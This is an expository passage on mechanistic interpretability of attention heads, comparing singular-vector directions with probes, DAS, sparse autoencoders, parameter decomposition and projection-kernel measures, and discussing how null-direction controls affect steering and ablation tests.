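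The pronoun results for GPT-2 small contain a case of this kind. In head 10.9, changing the gender in the prompt moves the output by 8.5 along the first write direction and by 5.9 along the second. If no other pair contributes, the difference of means for that head is about 35 degrees from the first direction and 55 degrees from the second. Contributions from other pairs would make both angles larger. Rotating the two write directions within their plane would put all of this gender signal along one of them, with a change of 10.3. The singular vectors therefore seem to be the wrong basis for gender in this head, although they may span the right plane.

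An SAE for attention usually learns from the output of a whole layer, so one of its directions can combine several heads. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions can also damage the model's performance, even when the reconstructions are very accurate. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of models that control robots. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, one of these models, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet using its reconstructions lowered the success rate from 68% to zero. Another robot model still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested. To avoid this damage when editing a feature, they added only the change in the reconstruction to the original activation, which preserves what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

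### Directions that predict but don't steer

A probe can predict a property almost perfectly from a direction that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. Using layer 8 activations from Llama 2 7B at the last token of each name, they fitted an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which penalizes large weights) and a DAS direction to birth year. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along each direction with the component from another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match.

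| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The order reverses between the two columns. Swapping along the least-squares direction left the same error as no edit. The least-squares probe's low prediction error partly reflects overfitting, because the probe had 4,096 weights and the researchers measured the error on the 8,000 prompts used to fit it. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because in a small transformer for which they could list every possible input, the least-squares probe again predicted best, and its error after an intervention was about 110 times that of the ridge probe.

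The cause is the way least squares sets its weights. On each principal component of the activations, a probe puts a weight of

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose one component has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the target, and another has variance 0.01 and covariance 0.005. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.5, so the nearly constant component dominates. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.005. Too large a penalty also made interventions less accurate, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by testing interventions, which removes some of a probe's advantage in cost.

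In the single-task model derived earlier, the best read direction for a feature x_1 was Σ^-1 x_1, which is the least-squares probe for that feature. Multiplying this direction by Σ, the covariance of the head's input, gives x_1. A researcher who wants to edit a feature upstream should therefore probably try Σr_k as well as the OV read direction r_k.

The comparison with probes is limited because the model may not compute a probe's prediction, whereas a head does compute r_k · c. Changing that number must therefore change the head's output. It is still uncertain whether a read direction matches one feature and whether later layers use the result.

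### When a swap works through an unused pathway

DAS avoids the probe's problem by training on the outcome of interventions, but a successful swap can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this danger. For example, a network might turn an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x), and output twice the second number plus the third. The output x then comes entirely from the third number. The first number equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

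The direction (1, 1, 0)/1.41 leaves out the third number. Swapping along it from an input of 3 into an input of 1 adds (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), which gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the swap had transferred the value of x. The edit took the information from the unused first number and carried it into the dormant second number.

Makelov and his co-authors found such directions in GPT-2 small by training them on the hidden activations of an MLP during the indirect-object task. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. That part can be large because the matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. They also described a successful case, in which a direction in the residual stream carries the signal of the S-inhibition heads.

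In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would find natural and desirable, and that the illusions in the real examples came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. The two sides disagree mainly about how often the problem occurs and what to call it. Both accept that the toy network behaves as described, and it seems right to conclude from it that a correct output after a swap doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

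The simplest version of the illusion cannot occur with OV read directions, because every r_k lies in the subspace that the head reads and so has no component in the null space of its OV matrix. Computing the directions from the weights also helps avoid the illusion, because no training process searches for a direction that produces the desired output.

Write directions have less protection. Suppose a head contributes 1 along w_1 and −1 along w_2 on one prompt, and −1 and 1 on its counterfactual. If a later component reads only the sum of these contributions, the head normally has no influence on it, because the sum is zero on both prompts. Replacing only a_1, the coefficient along w_1, with its counterfactual value makes both contributions −1, so the component receives −2. This may change the prediction, although the head never produces this signal on either prompt. Replacing both coefficients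 together keeps the sum at zero.

Swapping a single singular direction can easily produce an effect through a pathway that the head doesn't normally use when the SVD has mixed two features into a sum and a difference. To check for this, researchers can swap the direction alone, then together with the directions whose coefficients vary with it. If the effect vanishes in the joint swap, the single direction was working through such a pathway. This check is more important when a method selects directions by the success of an intervention, as trained masks do.

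### Learning rank-one pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition, like the SVD, expresses a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with one direction it reads and one it writes, but it chooses the pieces differently. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the method to an entire small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In the paper version of the same work, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) liken it to an SVD with more pieces than the rank of the matrix, each piece collecting weights with similar downstream effects.

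In rough outline, training splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, so the total always equals the original matrix. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. The importance is the lowest strength the piece may take, so a piece with importance 0.4 may take any strength from 0.4 to 1, which is full strength. The procedure then weakens pieces within these limits, runs the model, and penalises any change in its predictions. Further penalties push importances down, discourage pieces that matter on many tokens, and keep the remainder small.

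The procedure chooses some of the strengths at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that damages the predictions most. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tests only their joint removal would classify both as unimportant. The adversarial search would remove one and keep the other, and the large error would force training to mark both as important. Training masks at a single setting, as was done for GPT-2 small, does not include this test.

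The parameter decomposition objective doesn't require perpendicular directions. In the two-task model from earlier, a head maps x_1 to y_1 and x_2 to y_2, and the inputs are 60 degrees apart. One natural piece detects x_1 and writes y_1, and the other detects x_2 and writes y_2. When only x_1 is present, the second piece writes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output. The SVD instead gives a sum and a difference, and both are needed for either input. The natural pieces would score better on the objective because fewer of them are needed at a time, even though their read directions aren't perpendicular.

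A piece can also span several heads. A layer's W_V stacks the value matrices of all its heads, so one rank-one piece has a single read direction but can pass what it reads to every head. A piece of W_O can likewise collect from every head and write along a single direction. Braun and colleagues give a formula for combining query and key pieces within a head, and the same algebra works for the OV matrix:

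W_OV = sum over i and j of (p_i · q_j) y_i v_j^T

Here, value piece j reads the vector v_j and passes q_j to this head. Output piece i takes p_i from the head and writes y_i. Any value piece can connect to any output piece, so the pieces are not paired one-to-one as singular vectors are in the SVD.

Behaviour doesn't determine W_V or W_O individually, but this mostly doesn't matter when decomposing them separately. Replacing W_V by A W_V changes q_j and p_i but not v_j, y_i or the effect of removing each piece. Only details of the training, such as the penalty on the remainder, depend on the choice of A.

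#### What the pieces in the attention weights do

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were still in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. The second layer used 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. Its six OV matrices have up to 768 singular pairs in total, so the decomposition needed fewer directions than the SVD, although it could have used more. However, that layer used the fewest pieces of the four, so it may not be typical.

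Many of the value pieces have clear labels. One responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about time, such as "December" and "2002". Most query and key pieces have weight in every head of the layer, and the value and output pieces seem similarly spread out. Braun and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of shared computation, because a piece can have weight in a head without that head mattering. They support it with QK ablations, in which removing one query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once.

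For the OV matrices, the researchers asked whether the heads that attend to recent tokens move the same information. After weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it, they found that the heads' read subspaces overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly less. The write subspaces overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly more. They call these effects very weak. If the effects are real, a shared attention pattern lets several heads gather different information from the same token, and studying one head would reveal only part of that information.

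One example involves gender, as does the pronoun swap in GPT-2 small. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. A value piece in the last layer detects that "princess" is female, and an output piece writes this information at "lost". Removing the output piece changes the top prediction to "his".

Braun and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her". Without adversarial testing, six pieces gave it a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. When an adversary could set the strengths of the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six pieces produce the right word, but they don't include the pieces that normally suppress competing predictions. This result is a reason for caution about any small circuit found by training masks, including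 a small set of OV directions.

#### Costs and limits

Computing the SVD of a head takes a fraction of a second, whereas parameter decomposition requires training thousands of pieces and a second network, and searching for damaging combinations during training. The largest model that Braun and colleagues decomposed is about half the size of GPT-2 small. They suggest saving computation by decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts, but this misses pieces that matter on other texts.

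The decomposition is also far from exact. Using the importances directly as strengths raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training compute. An adversary produces a KL divergence of only 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces strongly affect the model's output. Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can exploit random interference between unused weights, but they aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

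They did not compare the method with the SVD on attention weights, so their results don't settle the question about singular vectors. They did compare it with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse units. The method had a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units when each was trained in its standard way, but the advantage shrank when both had matching objectives.

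### The whole subspace as the unit

Another way to handle mixed singular vectors is to interpret a head's whole subspace, which doesn't change when the directions inside it are mixed. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compare heads only by their subspaces in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*.

If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one head's write subspace, and those of U' span the subspace that a later head reads for its queries, keys or values, the projection kernel is

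PK = ‖U^T U'‖²

which is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. When two subspaces share exactly five directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 5. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

The composition score of Elhage and colleagues weights each overlap by its singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate it. The score also depends on how one prepares the weights. An earlier measure, in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), uses only the largest cosine between the main write directions of a first-layer OV matrix and the main read directions of a second-layer QK matrix. The projection kernel counts all directions equally.

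In GPT-2 small, the projection kernel and the composition score agree closely across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. These top pairs matter most for finding circuits, and among them the projection kernel fits earlier findings better. It gives high scores to the connections from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers.

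These successes are all for connections from an OV matrix to a QK matrix. Among connections from one head's output to another head's value input, only one of the 20 highest-scoring was between two heads with known roles, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found the pattern hard to interpret. The method is therefore least informative when both matrices are OV matrices.

The projection kernel (PK) also can't locate a channel within the subspace. If two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise unrelated, PK rises from 5.3 to about 6.2, but slightly more overlap across all 64 dimensions would give the same value. Merullo and colleagues found that one singular component of head 8.10 controls a later head's attention while the head's other components don't, which is hard to explain if the whole subspace is the smallest meaningful unit. Removing the entire write subspace from a head's output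 is also equivalent to ablating the head. The subspace seems more useful for finding which heads are connected than for finding what they communicate.

### What a fair test would control for

Comparing a singular vector with other directions requires edits of equal size, and size can be measured in several ways. Removing a write direction w_k from a head changes the head's OV matrix by the gain s_k. If two write directions have gains of 3 and 1, removing the direction halfway between them changes the matrix by 2.24. Removing the first singular vector always changes the matrix at least as much as removing any other single direction, so that vector has an advantage in an ablation test even if it represents nothing in particular.

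Comparing steering vectors at equal length can still be unfair, because the model may be far more sensitive to one direction than to another. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead adjusts the strength of each vector until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1. The remaining differences then reflect how well each vector targets the behaviour. The match holds only for that kind of unrelated text.

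A test also needs suitable directions to compare against, usually called null directions:

- **Random directions in the head's write subspace.** A random direction in the full residual stream of GPT-2 small has only about 8% of its squared length in that subspace, so beating it may show only that the head's outputs matter.
- **Rotated singular bases.** Researchers could train masks in several rotations of the 64 write directions and see whether they need more directions than in the singular basis. Unlike Franco and colleagues' rotation of QK vectors, this leaves the matrix unchanged.
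- **Write directions from other heads.** These come from trained weights too, and show whether an effect is specific to the head.

The number of random draws limits how strong a conclusion can be. With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of the draws beats the real direction. Testing all 64 write directions of a head at a threshold of 0.01, corrected for the 64 tests, would take about 6,400 draws per direction.

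#### How the null directions change the verdict

Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They built it by averaging the differences between paired activations at layer 28. Over 128 test items, the vector shifted their measure of the behaviour by an average of 4.23. They compared this shift with the effects of three sets of 320 null directions at the same KL divergence. They made the last set by reversing the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging.

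| Null directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Stronger than the real vector | Standard deviation of cosines with the real vector | Real vector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the full residual stream | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Random in the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | No |

The same vector looks specific against two sets of null directions but not against the third, the random-sign vectors. Their similarity to the real vector helps explain the difference. A quarter of them have a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it have cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they are partly copies of the vector they are supposed to test. Luo and colleagues don't take this as proof that the random-sign comparison is invalid, but it limits what can be concluded from a failure. The vector also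 failed a stricter requirement, based on the prompts where it worked worst, against all three sets. Luo and colleagues hadn't measured how easily a good vector could fail that requirement.

OV controls would have the same problem. A random direction in a 64-dimensional write subspace typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with w_k, so it is a fairly independent comparison. Rotating w_k by 45 degrees toward its neighbour gives a direction whose cosine with w_k is 0.71, so the two should have similar effects. Reporting these cosines with the results would show whether a test failed because w_k is not special or because the controls resemble it.

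A study of SAE directions shows the opposite danger, that controls can be too easy to beat. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on synthetic medical notes and tried to stop them revealing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each model, layer and type of information, they chose the SAE feature whose suppression most reduced the probability of the private text. By that measure alone, suppression looked successful in 17 of the 36 cases. Only one case still passed when they also required the private text to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens and the effect to be at least five times that of a random direction of equal length.

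For names at layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen feature had a clearly larger effect than random directions in the full space. But when Lee and colleagues compared it with 20 other directions from the same SAE, 14 had a larger effect than the chosen one. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all 20 did. An SAE's directions tend to lie where the model's activations vary, so random directions in the full space are a weak baseline for any of them. Singular vectors from trained weights may have the same advantage, so it is important to compare them with the same head's other directions.

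In the one case that passed, names at layer 16 of Llama, the direction met a demanding standard. None of the 20 SAE directions came close to matching its effect, and suppressing it changed the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests by no more than one percentage point. In two of the failed cases, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy by between 12 and 34 points.
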